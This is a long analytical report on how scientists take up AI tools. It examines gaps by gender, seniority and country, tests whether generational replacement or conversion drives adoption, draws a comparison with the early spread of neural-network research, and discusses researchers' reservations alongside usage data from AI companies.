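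German researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition offer one explanation for the gender gap, though it again dates from 2024. They found that women used AI less because they were less familiar with it, not because they had less ability or more negative beliefs about it. The study's lead author, Marina Chugunova, said in Horizons' *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision* that women who had explored AI used it just as often as men.

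However, people become familiar with a tool by using it, so low familiarity may be a result of low use as well as a cause. The published article uses more cautious wording, describing the gender gap as "closely associated" with familiarity. Chugunova also told Horizons that the data couldn't show why women were less likely to explore AI in the first place.

Familiarity with AI in general doesn't explain the gender gap in coding agent use either. Among people who had already tried AI for research, Anthropic found a slightly larger gap than in the full sample. O'Brien and colleagues found that men made up 72.7% of those who mainly used developer tools, but only 50.9% of those who mainly used general chatbots. Among the software engineering researchers, 80% of men and 73% of women used generative AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Like the career gap, the gender gap seems to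 be widest for the tools most closely tied to programming.

### AI-assisted writing

Text offers a way to study researchers who would never answer a survey. The study of AI-assisted writing by Liu and colleagues covers biomedical papers that journals accepted between 2021 and 2024, so it is another earlier reading. Its method treats the sentences of each paper as a mixture of two kinds, one typical of human writing and one typical of AI:

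$$P(\text{sentence}) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(\text{sentence}) + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}(\text{sentence})$$

The researchers estimated α, the share of AI-generated sentences in each paper, by finding the value that made the paper's sentences most probable. They used the introduction and discussion, where authors have the most freedom in how they write. The estimate mainly reflects heavier rewriting and drafting, because light proofreading barely affects it.

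The method classed 3.8% of sentences from non-English-speaking countries as AI-generated before ChatGPT's release and 19.3% by the end of 2024. For English-speaking countries, the share rose from 5.7% to 17.1%. Most of the sentences flagged before the release must be false alarms, so the increases are more informative than the levels.

The seniority gap that Liu and colleagues found among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a project, appeared wherever those authors worked. Among first authors, who usually write the draft, the gap was clear only in English-speaking countries. Elsewhere, the increase for senior first authors was just 0.2 percentage points smaller than for junior ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study covered so many papers that a small sample can't explain this result, so the gap really was close to zero.

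Language is the most plausible explanation. A senior scientist in Brazil or China who has to draft a paper in English can save as much effort with AI as a junior one. AI-assisted writing tended to grow more in countries where adults' English was weaker (the correlation between growth and English proficiency was −0.65). It rose by 10.2 percentage points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands. Among corresponding authors, it grew about as much for established researchers in non-English-speaking countries as for less established ones in English-speaking countries.

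Language might also explain part of the seniority gap within English-speaking countries. Liu and colleagues classified authors by where they worked, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston counted as working in an English-speaking country. If non-native English speakers are more common among postdocs than among professors, junior authors would show more AI-assisted writing even if seniority had no effect.

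The results for corresponding authors describe research groups at least as much as individual habits, because each paper receives one estimate but several people may have written it. If a 62-year-old professor never uses AI but a postdoc drafts their joint paper with ChatGPT, the professor's record will show AI-assisted writing. Conversely, a professor who uses AI every day can appear not to use it if a student who avoids AI writes their joint paper.

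Grant proposals are easier to link to one person, because each project has a named leader. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) examined the public summaries of projects funded by Japan's main government research grants. It classed 6.9% of assistant professors' abstracts as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of associate professors' and 4.4% of professors'. Although the rate fell with rank, professors led the most projects and so had the largest number of such abstracts, 890. This count reasonably supports the study's suggestion that older researchers may use AI too. The percentages probably understate current use, because the data start in fiscal year 2022, which began before ChatGPT's release.

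Prestige seems to have opposite effects on the use of AI for writing and for coding. Liu and colleagues found that AI-assisted writing grew less in papers from the top 100 institutions than in other papers. Anthropic found that researchers at the top 25 universities were 40% more likely than others to use coding agents. Scientists at prestigious universities may already have colleagues and editors who can improve their English, so they may gain less from a chatbot. They may also be more likely to know someone who can show them how to use an agent. Neither study tested these explanations, but the contrast suggests that a group that readily adopts AI for one task may not do so for another.

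### Changing direction without AI-assisted writing

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found that senior researchers were quicker than junior ones to change what they work on, which one might not expect if senior researchers use AI less because they are set in their ways. They followed the publications of 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and measured how far the references in each new paper departed from what its author had recently cited, a distance they call the pivot size.

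Among scientists at an advanced career stage, the average pivot rose from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, an increase of about 15%. Among junior scientists it stayed roughly the same. However, younger scientists' papers showed more AI-assisted writing.

This result is hard to reconcile with Evans's claim that older scientists are largely immune to new ideas. But it doesn't prove that senior scientists had become more adventurous on their own. They often publish with younger people who bring new topics, and collaboration was becoming more varied at the same time. By 2025 the average scientist's collaborators came from 5.2 fields, while Zheng and colleagues expected 4.4 from the earlier trend.

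It also doesn't show that AI made anyone change direction. Individual scientists with more AI-assisted writing did make larger pivots, with a correlation of 0.23, but they were already more exploratory before ChatGPT existed. Changing field is a poor measure of AI adoption. AI-assisted writing is a somewhat better one, since Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which people who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to use it for other research tasks. It would still miss a professor who uses an agent for analysis but writes without AI.

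### Why rank matters more for some tools

The four sources that give figures for junior and senior groups used different definitions, but their results can be set side by side:

| Measure | Source | Junior group | Senior group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI in software engineering research | Trinkenreich and colleagues | 86% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Frequent AI use for information and editing | Springer Nature | 48% | 34% | 1.4 |
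| Grant abstracts classed as AI-generated | *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* | 6.9% | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| Coding agent more than once a week | Anthropic | just over 25% | less than half of that | more than 2 |

The ratios partly reflect how common each behaviour is. When 66% of the senior group already use a tool, the junior group's rate can't be twice as high. In percentage points, the gap for coding agents is at least 13, close to Springer Nature's 14. But the social scientists also differed more in their use of agents than in their use of AI generally, so the contrast between the tools probably isn't only due to how the ratios are calculated.

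Differences in daily work could explain much of the gap in AI use between career stages. Doctoral students and postdocs clean data and write code, while professors spend more of their time on supervision, teaching, grant proposals and committees, where a coding agent is less useful.

A difference in who analyses data could produce roughly the gap that Anthropic found, even if professors and students were equally willing to use agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of doctoral students and 45% of tenured professors analyse data themselves, and that 28% of those who do, at either rank, use an agent every week. Then 25% of all doctoral students would use agents weekly, but only 13% of all tenured professors.

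The German survey gives this explanation some support. Researchers there used AI more for the tasks that took up most of their time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. But the kind of work matters, and "hands-on" is too broad a term for it. Chugunova described three types of researcher to Horizons: line managers, analysts and "doers". The doers, who do manual and technical tasks, were the most sceptical about AI, which Chugunova found unsurprising because AI has little to offer them. Managers tended to use it to polish text. So a professor who spends the week on grant proposals has plenty of use for a chatbot and hardly any for a coding agent, while a technician who grows cell cultures may need neither. This would explain why seniority makes less difference to the use of chatbots.

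A proper test would compare junior and senior researchers who spend the same number of hours analysing data. Yang's GitHub sample comes closest, since everyone in it programs, and its senior scientists did not lag behind. Agents may bring some senior people back to technical work. In a collection of examples from Harvard Physics, Professor Matthew Schwartz used Claude Code for an entire particle physics calculation, split into 102 tasks over 270 sessions. These examples don't show how common such use is among senior researchers.

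Yang suggests that AI use is lowest in mid-career because of risk. Researchers who are trying to get tenure may not want to experiment with an unfamiliar tool, while a tenured professor can risk wasting a month. Messeri gives a similar explanation for why established geologists could risk supporting plate tectonics early.

The explanation does not fully account for the use of coding agents. Doctoral students have even less job security than assistant professors, yet they are among the heaviest users. The low point also includes people who published their first paper 3 to 10 years ago, many of whom are still postdocs, a group with high agent use in Anthropic's survey. Using an agent also carries less risk to a researcher's reputation than defending an unpopular theory, because an agent's work is hard to spot in a finished paper. The remaining danger is an undetected error in one of the few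 papers on which a tenure decision depends. If this danger holds people back, use should rise soon after tenure, and researchers in permanent jobs without a tenure review should show no dip.

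## How much of the spread can new generations explain?

If junior researchers use AI more than senior ones, its use should rise as the senior ones retire. This is replacement, in which a practice spreads because non-users leave the profession and users enter it. A practice can also spread by conversion, when people already in the profession adopt it. The two can look identical in a single survey. But replacement can't happen faster than people enter and leave research, and researchers have probably taken up AI too quickly for replacement to explain most of the rise.

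### Age, period and cohort

An age effect comes from a person's stage of life or career. Professors sit on more committees than students do, for example. A cohort effect comes from when someone entered the profession, as when a student who learns to program with an agent goes on doing so for forty years. A period effect, such as the release of a much better model, reaches everyone at about the same time. These effects are hard to separate because one equation links them:

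$$\text{age} = \text{survey year} - \text{birth year}$$

Everyone who is 60 in a 2026 survey was born in 1965 or 1966, so the survey has no 60-year-olds from different generations to compare. Career age has the same problem.

Suppose a 2026 survey finds that 50% of researchers in their first five years use AI regularly, compared with 30% of those who started 20 years earlier. These invented figures fit two quite different histories:

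| Years in research | Use in 2026 | Use in 2046 if habits stay with the cohort | Use in 2046 if habits depend on career stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 21–25 | 30% | 50% | 30% |

The 14-point gap that Springer Nature found between its least and most experienced respondents is compatible with two explanations. If habits stay with the cohort, the juniors of 2026 will still use AI in 2046, and the gap will have closed as they replaced older researchers. If habits depend on career stage, many of those juniors will have stopped using AI as their work changed, and the gap will last as long as careers keep their current pattern.

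Repeating the survey doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that AI use changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth:

$$\text{use} = \text{constant} + a \cdot \text{age} + p \cdot \text{survey year} + c \cdot \text{birth year}$$

Since age minus survey year plus birth year is always zero, adding any number to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* leaves the predictions unchanged. More surveys can reveal bends and sudden jumps, but they can't determine the three straight-line trends without an outside assumption.

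Telling conversion from replacement doesn't require all three. If researchers follow people born in 1966 from one survey to the next, the birth year stays fixed and use changes by *a* + *p* points a year, a sum the surveys do determine. As long as the group has kept roughly the same members, a change in its habits is conversion, whether it happened because people got older or because the tools improved.

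Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) compares Americans' chatbot use in 2024 with results from 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026. The membership of an age group changes slowly as people have birthdays. The group aged 30 to 49 covers 20 birth years, and only two of them are new after two years. If birth years are about equal in size, new members could raise the group's use by at most 10 percentage points, even if all of them used chatbots and none of the people they replaced did.

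| Age group | 2024 | 2026 | Rise in points | Most that new members could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 11 | 17 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 20 | 10 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 13 |

Many people in their thirties and forties must have started using chatbots during those two years. The evidence is weaker for people aged 50 to 64, because sampling error might explain the 4 points above the limit, although the limit rests on an extreme assumption. Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. The new wording probably hid some of the rise, because someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would count in 2024 but perhaps not in 2026.

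Liu and colleagues found similar evidence among scientists. The senior authors they studied all started publishing long before ChatGPT, yet AI-assisted writing increased in their papers too. Younger co-authors may have produced some of it.

### The turnover limit

The same reasoning gives a limit for a whole profession. Let *A* be the share of researchers who use AI. Each year a share *r* of researchers leaves, and an equal number of new people arrive. Let *l* be the share of leavers who use AI and *e* the share of entrants who do. If nobody who stays changes their habits, the yearly change in *A* is

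$$\Delta A = r(e - l)$$

Since *e* and *l* are both between 0 and 1, the change can't exceed *r*. With turnover of 4% a year, replacement can add at most 4 percentage points a year, and only if every entrant uses AI and no leaver does. If 80% of entrants and 40% of leavers use AI, replacement adds 1.6 points a year.

Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, has surveyed researchers around the world about AI twice. In *Insights 2024* (2024), 37% of researchers had used AI for a specific work purpose. In *Researcher of the Future* (2025), 58% had used AI tools for work. The first survey ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and the second in August and September 2025, so they were 18 to 21 months apart. The table shows how much of the 21-point rise replacement could explain over 18 months:

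| Yearly turnover | Average time in research | Upper limit | If entrants' use is 40 points above leavers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 6 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 10 years | 15 points | 6 points |

Both turnover rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. Using the longest possible gap of 21 months raises the upper limits to 7 and 17.5 points, still below the 21-point rise. For replacement to explain the whole rise, 12% to 14% of researchers would have to leave every year, and all of them would have to be non-users. With the more realistic 40-point difference, 30% to 35% would have to leave every year.

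Turnover might be that high in some groups. If doctoral students take five years to finish, about 20% leave each year. But departing students are young and have often used AI, so replacing them changes the total much less than the upper limit suggests. Replacement has the most effect when the people leaving are non-users. Long-serving professors are more likely to be non-users, but few of them leave each year.

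The calculation also assumes a workforce of constant size. If the workforce grows by a share *g* and every entrant uses AI, the upper limit becomes

$$\Delta A \le \frac{r + g(1 - A)}{1 + g}$$

Assuming 5% growth a year, the limit over 18 months rises from 6 points to about 10 with 4% turnover, and from 15 to about 18 with 10% turnover. Newcomers could then explain more of the rise, but not all of it at either turnover rate.

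The research workforce is also shifting toward low- and middle-income countries. They had 13% of the world's published researchers in 1994 and now have more than half, according to the press release *Elsevier and Research4Life report finds researchers in low- and middle-income countries* (2026). Their share has grown by an average of a little over one percentage point a year. Even if researchers in those countries were 30 points more likely to use AI than researchers elsewhere, a shift of 2 points over 18 months would raise the worldwide share of researchers using AI by only 0.6 points.

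### How comparable are Elsevier's two surveys?

The two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether any particular researcher changed their habits. The 2024 figure comes from 2,284 researchers, 292 of whom were also clinicians, and the 2025 figure from 3,234 researchers and research leaders in universities, companies and research institutes. With samples this large, chance could shift the 21-point rise by only about 3 points in either direction, but differences in who replied could have a larger effect.

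The smaller share of corporate researchers in the second sample can't explain the rise. Elsevier's 2024 survey included 300 corporate researchers, of whom 38% had used AI for work, almost the same as researchers overall (*New Report from Elsevier Reveals Corporate Researchers Ready to Embrace AI*, 2024). The 2025 survey included 122, of whom a third hadn't yet used AI at work (*New data from Elsevier finds one in three corporate researchers have not*). Their use was therefore probably above average, so a larger corporate group would have raised the 2025 total slightly.

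Elsevier weighted both samples by geography, which limits the effect of more replies from one country. Among researchers and clinicians together, work use in 2024 was 39% in China, 30% in the United States and 22% in India. Moving a tenth of the sample's weight from India to China would have raised that year's overall figure by less than 2 points. Elsevier also left the 4% of people who weren't familiar with AI out of the 2024 percentages. Including them would lower the starting figure by a point or two and make the rise larger.

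The surveys' topics may also have biased the comparison. The 2024 survey was entirely about AI, while the 2025 one also covered funding, research integrity and moving abroad. If AI enthusiasts were especially likely to answer the 2024 survey, its 37% was too high and the true rise was more than 21 points.

The 58% figure and the 2024 figure both measure how many researchers have tried AI at work, not how many have adopted it. *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025) says that 58% "now use AI tools in their work". But Ian Evans (2026), in *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work*, writes that they "have already used" them, and the report itself uses similar wording. The 2024 question also asked whether people had used AI.

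Together, these problems don't threaten the conclusion if turnover is near 4%, because survey errors would have to account for about 15 of the 21 points. At 10% turnover, the upper limit leaves only 6 points unexplained, and a few biases in the same direction might add up to that. The case for conversion then depends on many leavers having used AI and many entrants not having used it.

Elsevier's later *Corporate R&D of the Future* doesn't extend the series because it describes AI use by employers, not by individual scientists. In the report, 55% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in research and development, and another 32% said it was running pilots. A respondent could report regular use because of a single department, even if most of the company's scientists don't use AI.

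Other surveys from 2026 also suggest that use has become common, although their samples differ too. Russia's Higher School of Economics surveyed about 1,200 scientists and found that 85% used AI, according to Российская газета's *Около 85% ученых применяют искусственный интеллект в своей работе* (2026). The newspaper reports that 68% used generative AI at least weekly and another 32% gave a different answer. Those shares add up to 100%, so they probably cover only the AI users, and about 58% of all the scientists would then be weekly users. In Codreanu and colleagues' survey, nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day.

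### How neural networks gained their researchers

The spread of neural networks is a comparable earlier change in research practice, because the researchers involved were asked when and why they had joined. Neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots, learn from data instead of following rules a programmer writes. Scientists had worked on them since the 1940s. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers argued that the perceptron, an early single-layer network, was fundamentally flawed. By the early 1970s, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. Interest revived in the 1980s, and by the end of that decade the field had several thousand researchers.

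Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, asked whether students had pioneered neural network research. They searched publications from 1988 and 1989, found addresses for 2,037 researchers in the field across 35 countries, and posted them a twelve-page questionnaire in February 1990. They received 720 replies, or 38.4% of the questionnaires presumed delivered. They classed the quarter of respondents who had entered the field before it became respectable as pioneers and used the rest as a control group.

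Nearly 70% of the pioneers had been students when they started, mostly doctoral students, compared with about 40% of the later entrants. For a closer comparison, Rappa and Debackere took 377 respondents in universities and separated those who had started as students from those who already had their highest degree:

| | Pioneers (95) | Later entrants (282) |
|---|---|---|
| Started as students | nearly 70% | about 54% |
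| Average starting age, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average starting age, established scientists | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Average professional experience of established scientists at entry | 8.1 years | 8.8 years |

The gap in the share of students is smaller among academics, but still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011).

Newcomers to science were overrepresented among the pioneers, as replacement would predict. But most of the field's growth came later, and the later entrants included many established scientists. Among later entrants in academia, about 46% had their highest degree before they started on neural networks. In the full sample, which included industrial and government laboratories, the share was about 60%. Conversion thus supplied roughly half of the later growth, or somewhat more.

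The students' share of the pioneers may also be inflated. The survey reached only people who were still publishing on neural networks in the late 1980s, and Rappa and Debackere warn that older pioneers were more likely to have retired from the field. This could explain the whole difference among academics only if about half of the established pioneers had left before the survey and all the student pioneers had stayed. That seems like a lot, but some had faced many years of hostility and little funding, so the bias could plausibly explain part of the difference.

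Rappa and Debackere suggest that students might take up an unpopular field more readily because they have no reputation to protect and may not know which ideas their elders consider hopeless. Messeri, by contrast, argues that senior geologists were better able to bear the risk of supporting plate tectonics. However, students often let their supervisors choose their topics, so a student may enter a field because a professor changed their mind about it.

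The respondents' motives don't point to a generational divide. Each person rated ten possible reasons for entering the field on a scale from 1 to 7. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to their intellectual interest in neural networks, and less to the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes, peer recognition and the availability of funding. These differences persisted after Rappa and Debackere accounted for age and professional experience.

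Students and established scientists gave much more similar answers. Among later entrants, students were less influenced by the availability of funding and the cost of getting started. Among pioneers, students put slightly less weight than established scientists on intellectual appeal and more on the chance to build a company. Pioneers planned to stay in the field for more than ten years, while later entrants, both students and graduates, planned to stay for two to five.

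People therefore differed more in how early they joined than in whether they were students at the time. An obvious weakness of the ratings is that people were recalling their decisions, some of them made many years before. Someone who backed neural networks while they were out of favor may prefer to remember acting from intellectual conviction rather than from a lack of other options.

The comparison with AI tools is imperfect because neural networks were a research topic, and moving to a new topic can mean giving up an old one. Adopting a tool should be easier, so it is less surprising that a large share of researchers tried AI within two years.

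### What turnover can still change

Once most researchers use AI, turnover can add few users, but it can still change the rules and customs around that use. Small groups often make the decisions about hiring, training and publishing, so a few departures can matter a great deal. For example, in a 20-person department, 9 people might be willing to let job candidates use a coding agent in a practical test, and 11 might not. If two opponents retire and two supporters replace them, support rises by only 10 percentage points, but a majority now favors changing the test.

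Peer review is one area where practice already differs from the rules. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied the messages of 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. More than a quarter of them used AI to assess manuscripts (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*), although many journals restrict or ban AI in peer review. These scientists chose to enrol, so the share among all reviewers is probably lower. New editors who have used AI throughout their careers might relax the bans, or they might enforce them more strictly because they know the tools' typical mistakes.

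Customs for disclosing AI use are also unsettled. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of the roughly 2,600 researchers surveyed by Oxford University Press felt there was a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use to journals. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors didn't acknowledge the extent of their use. If authors keep quiet because they expect older referees to disapprove, generational change could make them more open. But if they don't know what to write, clearer instructions would help much sooner. Oxford University Press updated its guidelines when it released the survey.

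Training may depend more on turnover, because supervisors tend to teach the methods they know. In Elsevier's 2025 survey, only 27% of researchers thought they had adequate training in using AI. As people who learned with these tools become supervisors, they can pass on what they know as part of running a laboratory. But universities could also train current supervisors, and British policy researchers have recommended ways for UKRI, the country's main public research funder, to encourage AI skills.

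Researchers can start using AI agents at any age, but the share who trained before chatbots existed changes only as people join and leave the profession. If the workforce stays the same size and everyone is equally likely to leave, the share who trained before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 will fall to half after about 17 years with 4% annual turnover, or about 7 years with 10%.

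## Researchers' reservations and how they shape use

Many researchers who took up AI quickly have serious doubts about it. Surveys and usage records suggest that these doubts often lead researchers to limit AI to certain tasks instead of avoiding it altogether.

### What researchers worry about

Most reservations concern accuracy, loss of skill, loss of enjoyment or professional identity, authorship and disclosure, law and confidentiality, or social and environmental harm. Different changes would remove different reservations. For example, a more accurate model would reassure an economist who fears wrong answers, but not one who holds back because they like writing code. It might increase the concern of an economist who fears forgetting how to code, since there would be fewer mistakes to fix by hand.

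Accuracy is the most common concern in several surveys. In the APPAM survey of policy researchers, 80% chose the option that included it. In *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), 75.9% of 79 students who had used AI for their theses worried about the accuracy of its output. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, Ai2, a research institute that builds AI models and tools for science, interviewed 17 scientists. Several described checking AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

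Doubts about accuracy also depend on how well people think they could do the task themselves. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which scientists described one occasion when they had programmed with AI. Less experienced programmers were more confident in the AI than in themselves, and the reverse was true of experienced programmers. Both groups may still agree about how accurate the tool is. Suppose both think it gets a certain task right 80% of the time. A beginner who would succeed 60% of the time has good reason to use it, but an expert who would succeed 95% of the time needs it to save a lot of time to make up for the extra errors.

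*How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (Mol, 2026) describes skill atrophy as the fear about AI that its author hears most often. It was less common among the thesis writers, 21.5% of whom felt they weren't thinking fully for themselves. Some researchers worry more about other people's skills than their own. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 433 people who had published in 50 sociology journals, conducted between January and June 2025. One respondent feared that easy use of AI for simple tasks might undermine the "key cognitive scaffolds that come from practice". Another thought students might lose the motivation to learn programming properly. A professor with this second worry could discourage students from using AI and still use it every day.

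Some researchers feel that AI threatens their enjoyment of research or their professional identity, but the evidence is mostly individual comments, which don't show how many feel this way. One participant in Trinkenreich and colleagues' survey of software engineering researchers called generative AI "a debasement of our art". Another complained that the field had "become a second-class AI community". Mol lists loss of joy among the main threats AI poses to science. Ai2's interviewees were divided between excitement about faster progress and deep concern about what role would be left for human scientists.

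Concerns about authorship and disclosure may lead people to hide their use of AI rather than use it less. 许 quotes the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann as saying that most journals allow authors to use AI if they declare it, but few declare it. Among the thesis writers, 38.0% were concerned about citing and handling sources, and 31.6% about following their institution's rules.

In the 2024 survey of Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, legal uncertainty was the most common obstacle by a narrow margin, but it affected only 17.6% of the researchers.

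Legal uncertainty can lead cautious researchers to avoid uses of AI that the law allows. For example, a hospital researcher who isn't sure about uploading interview transcripts might avoid chatbots entirely, or use them only for text that contains no patient data. Clearer rules could help in both cases. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 58.7% of the researchers expected high-level guidance from bodies such as the European Union, and 51.3% expected it from their own organisations.

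The sociologists worried more about social and environmental harm than about any other general drawback of AI. They also worried about how much control large technology companies have over the tools. Alvero and colleagues asked about nine concerns, and the average answer for seven fell between "concerned" and "very concerned". The German researchers were more optimistic, with 40.6% seeing more opportunities than risks for society and 22.2% seeing more risks.

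The two surveys asked different questions, and sociologists may be unusually alert to social harm because many of them study it. Only about 11% of the general sample of sociologists and 24% of those who had published computational work replied, so people with strong opinions may also be overrepresented. But this kind of reservation can persist however well the tools work, since a researcher may think a chatbot gives excellent answers and still object to the electricity it uses.

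### Do reservations prevent use?

Researchers can have reservations about AI tools and still use them regularly. About a third of the sociologists used generative AI for research at least once a week, but frequent and infrequent users alike had little trust in its output. Computational researchers had much the same attitudes as their colleagues, so unfamiliarity with technology is unlikely to explain the low trust.

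People can sensibly use a tool they distrust if they choose tasks where mistakes are easy to spot. The sociologists mostly used AI for help with writing, such as correcting grammar and rephrasing their own text. An author can usually tell whether a rephrased sentence still has the intended meaning. Some use is barely a choice, as with one respondent who used generative AI only because Google had added AI summaries to ordinary searches.

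Most of the thesis writers rated AI highly but had concerns about it. When asked whether AI had improved the quality of their revisions, 78.5% gave a score of 6 or 7 out of 7. Only 12.7% had no particular concern about AI, so at least 66% both gave a high score and had some concern. These figures cover only students who used AI, so they don't show how many others avoided it because of similar concerns.

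A 2024 Oxford University Press survey of 2,300 researchers gives further reason to doubt that sceptics avoid AI. Its report, *A generational divide*, found that 25% of early-career researchers had sceptical or challenging views of AI, compared with 19% of later-career researchers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on this six-point gap would be roughly 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In most other surveys, junior researchers use AI more than senior ones. The more sceptical group therefore seems to use AI more, although its sceptics could still be the ones who use it least.

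Oxford University Press invited two commentators to discuss the result, and they offered different explanations. Samantha-Kaye Johnston, a researcher at Oxford, pointed to job insecurity. Senior researchers were using AI for analysis that research assistants would normally do, which gave assistants good reason to worry. Early-career researchers might also fear that colleagues would think them too reliant on ChatGPT.

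Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge suggested that older people were more willing to tinker. They had learned to use computers when that meant typing commands and fixing problems, while many younger people had grown up with phones that just worked. Someone who expects a tool to work immediately may give up after one poor answer.

In Shevlin's explanation, sceptics have tried AI and largely stopped using it, whereas in Johnston's they might use it every day and still worry about their jobs. The percentages fit both explanations, but Johnston's seems more consistent with the high use among junior researchers. Shevlin's could apply to the minority who don't use AI.

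An earlier study, *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues, 2024), analysed 1,649 responses to *Nature*'s 2023 survey. Researchers who reported barriers scored 11% higher on a scale of how often they used generative AI, while those who lacked training resources scored 8% lower. The study estimated these differences using regression, which held other factors, such as career stage and discipline, constant.

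The 11% difference is smaller than it sounds. On the scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("every day"), a typical increase would be from 2 ("only a few times") to about 2.2.

The wording of the question also makes the result less surprising. *Nature* asked whether barriers prevented researchers or their teams from developing or using AI "as much as you would like". A researcher who didn't want to use AI could truthfully answer no, while an enthusiast who lacked computing power would answer yes, so the question partly measured how much people wanted to use AI. The specific barriers it listed were shortages of skills, training, computing power, funding and data. These are constraints rather than reservations, so the study is weak evidence about how reservations affect use.

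### How use can create reservations

Researchers may develop reservations because they use AI. Unlike non-users, they may see a chatbot invent a reference or have to work out how to keep the data they give it confidential. The fear of losing a skill may also become more personal once a tool does the work that kept the skill in practice.

In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, whom it described as some of the earliest adopters of AI, and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work (Anthropic, 2025). These people build AI for a living, so inexperience with it can't explain their concerns.

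Researchers may also stop using AI after a bad experience. Many of the non-users in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of 868 scientists who program said that AI had made them less productive when they tried it. Other non-users had no reservations about AI but thought their programming was too simple to need it, or were happy with resources they already had, such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers.

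It is easy to misread a single survey when influence runs in both directions. Suppose that 100 researchers try a coding agent with no prior doubts, and 40 of them find serious errors in its work. Of those 40, 25 stop using it and 15 carry on. A survey taken afterwards would produce these results:

| | People | Worried about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 75 | 15 (20%) |
| Non-users | 25 | 25 (100%) |

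In this invented case, everyone tried an agent, and all the worry came from using it. Some people then stopped because of their worry, so reservations did reduce use. A reader of this survey might wrongly conclude that worried people refuse to try agents at all.

The same difficulty affects a finding from the German survey. Researchers who used AI had more positive views of its effects on research quality, skill development and society. They may have started using AI because they already viewed it positively, or they may have come to like it through use. Disappointed users may also have stopped, leaving a more satisfied group. Separating these possibilities would require asking the same people about their doubts before they got access to a tool and again some months later.

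### Choosing what to delegate

A researcher with reservations may practise selective delegation, handing some tasks to AI and deliberately keeping others. The scientists Ai2 interviewed were keen for agents to process large data sets, write code, document experimental procedures and do administrative work. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring and developing new ideas. Before trusting an agent with their own studies, they wanted to be able to check its work, protect private information, recognise bias, see how it reached its answer and know who was responsible for the result.

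Three large studies from 2026, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give a broader view of what researchers hand over to AI. All three companies sell AI tools that researchers use, so they have a commercial interest in showing that AI is useful to science. They also have access to usage records that outsiders can't see, and these records don't rely on people's memory of what they did.

#### OpenAI's study of forming ideas

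For OpenAI's study, Liao and colleagues analysed more than 580,000 messages from the 1,819 scientists in the company's plan for academic researchers. These scientists had chosen to enrol and were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues. To protect the scientists' privacy, software sorted the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. But 68% of the scientists also sent at least three messages about exploring or refining research ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report on the study by a Chinese technology publication, gives a breakdown of those messages:

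| What the scientist wanted from ChatGPT | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| To improve an idea the scientist already had | 36% |
| To help with a specific question the scientist supplied | 35% |
| To propose research questions | 23% |
| Unclassified | 6% |

About 71% of these messages started with the scientist's own question or idea. Scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied it and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

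This could mean that scientists prefer to choose their own questions, but many may already have had an idea. The figures also don't show how much ChatGPT's suggestions affected what anyone went on to study. Chris Liao, one of the study's authors, told *Nature* that it is still unclear how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers. In the same coverage, the research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warned that scientists who use AI to find ideas may crowd into the same popular topics.

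Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. The rate was 38% for writing, 34% for research software and 34% for analysis of evidence and theory. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when a request required more scientific expertise.

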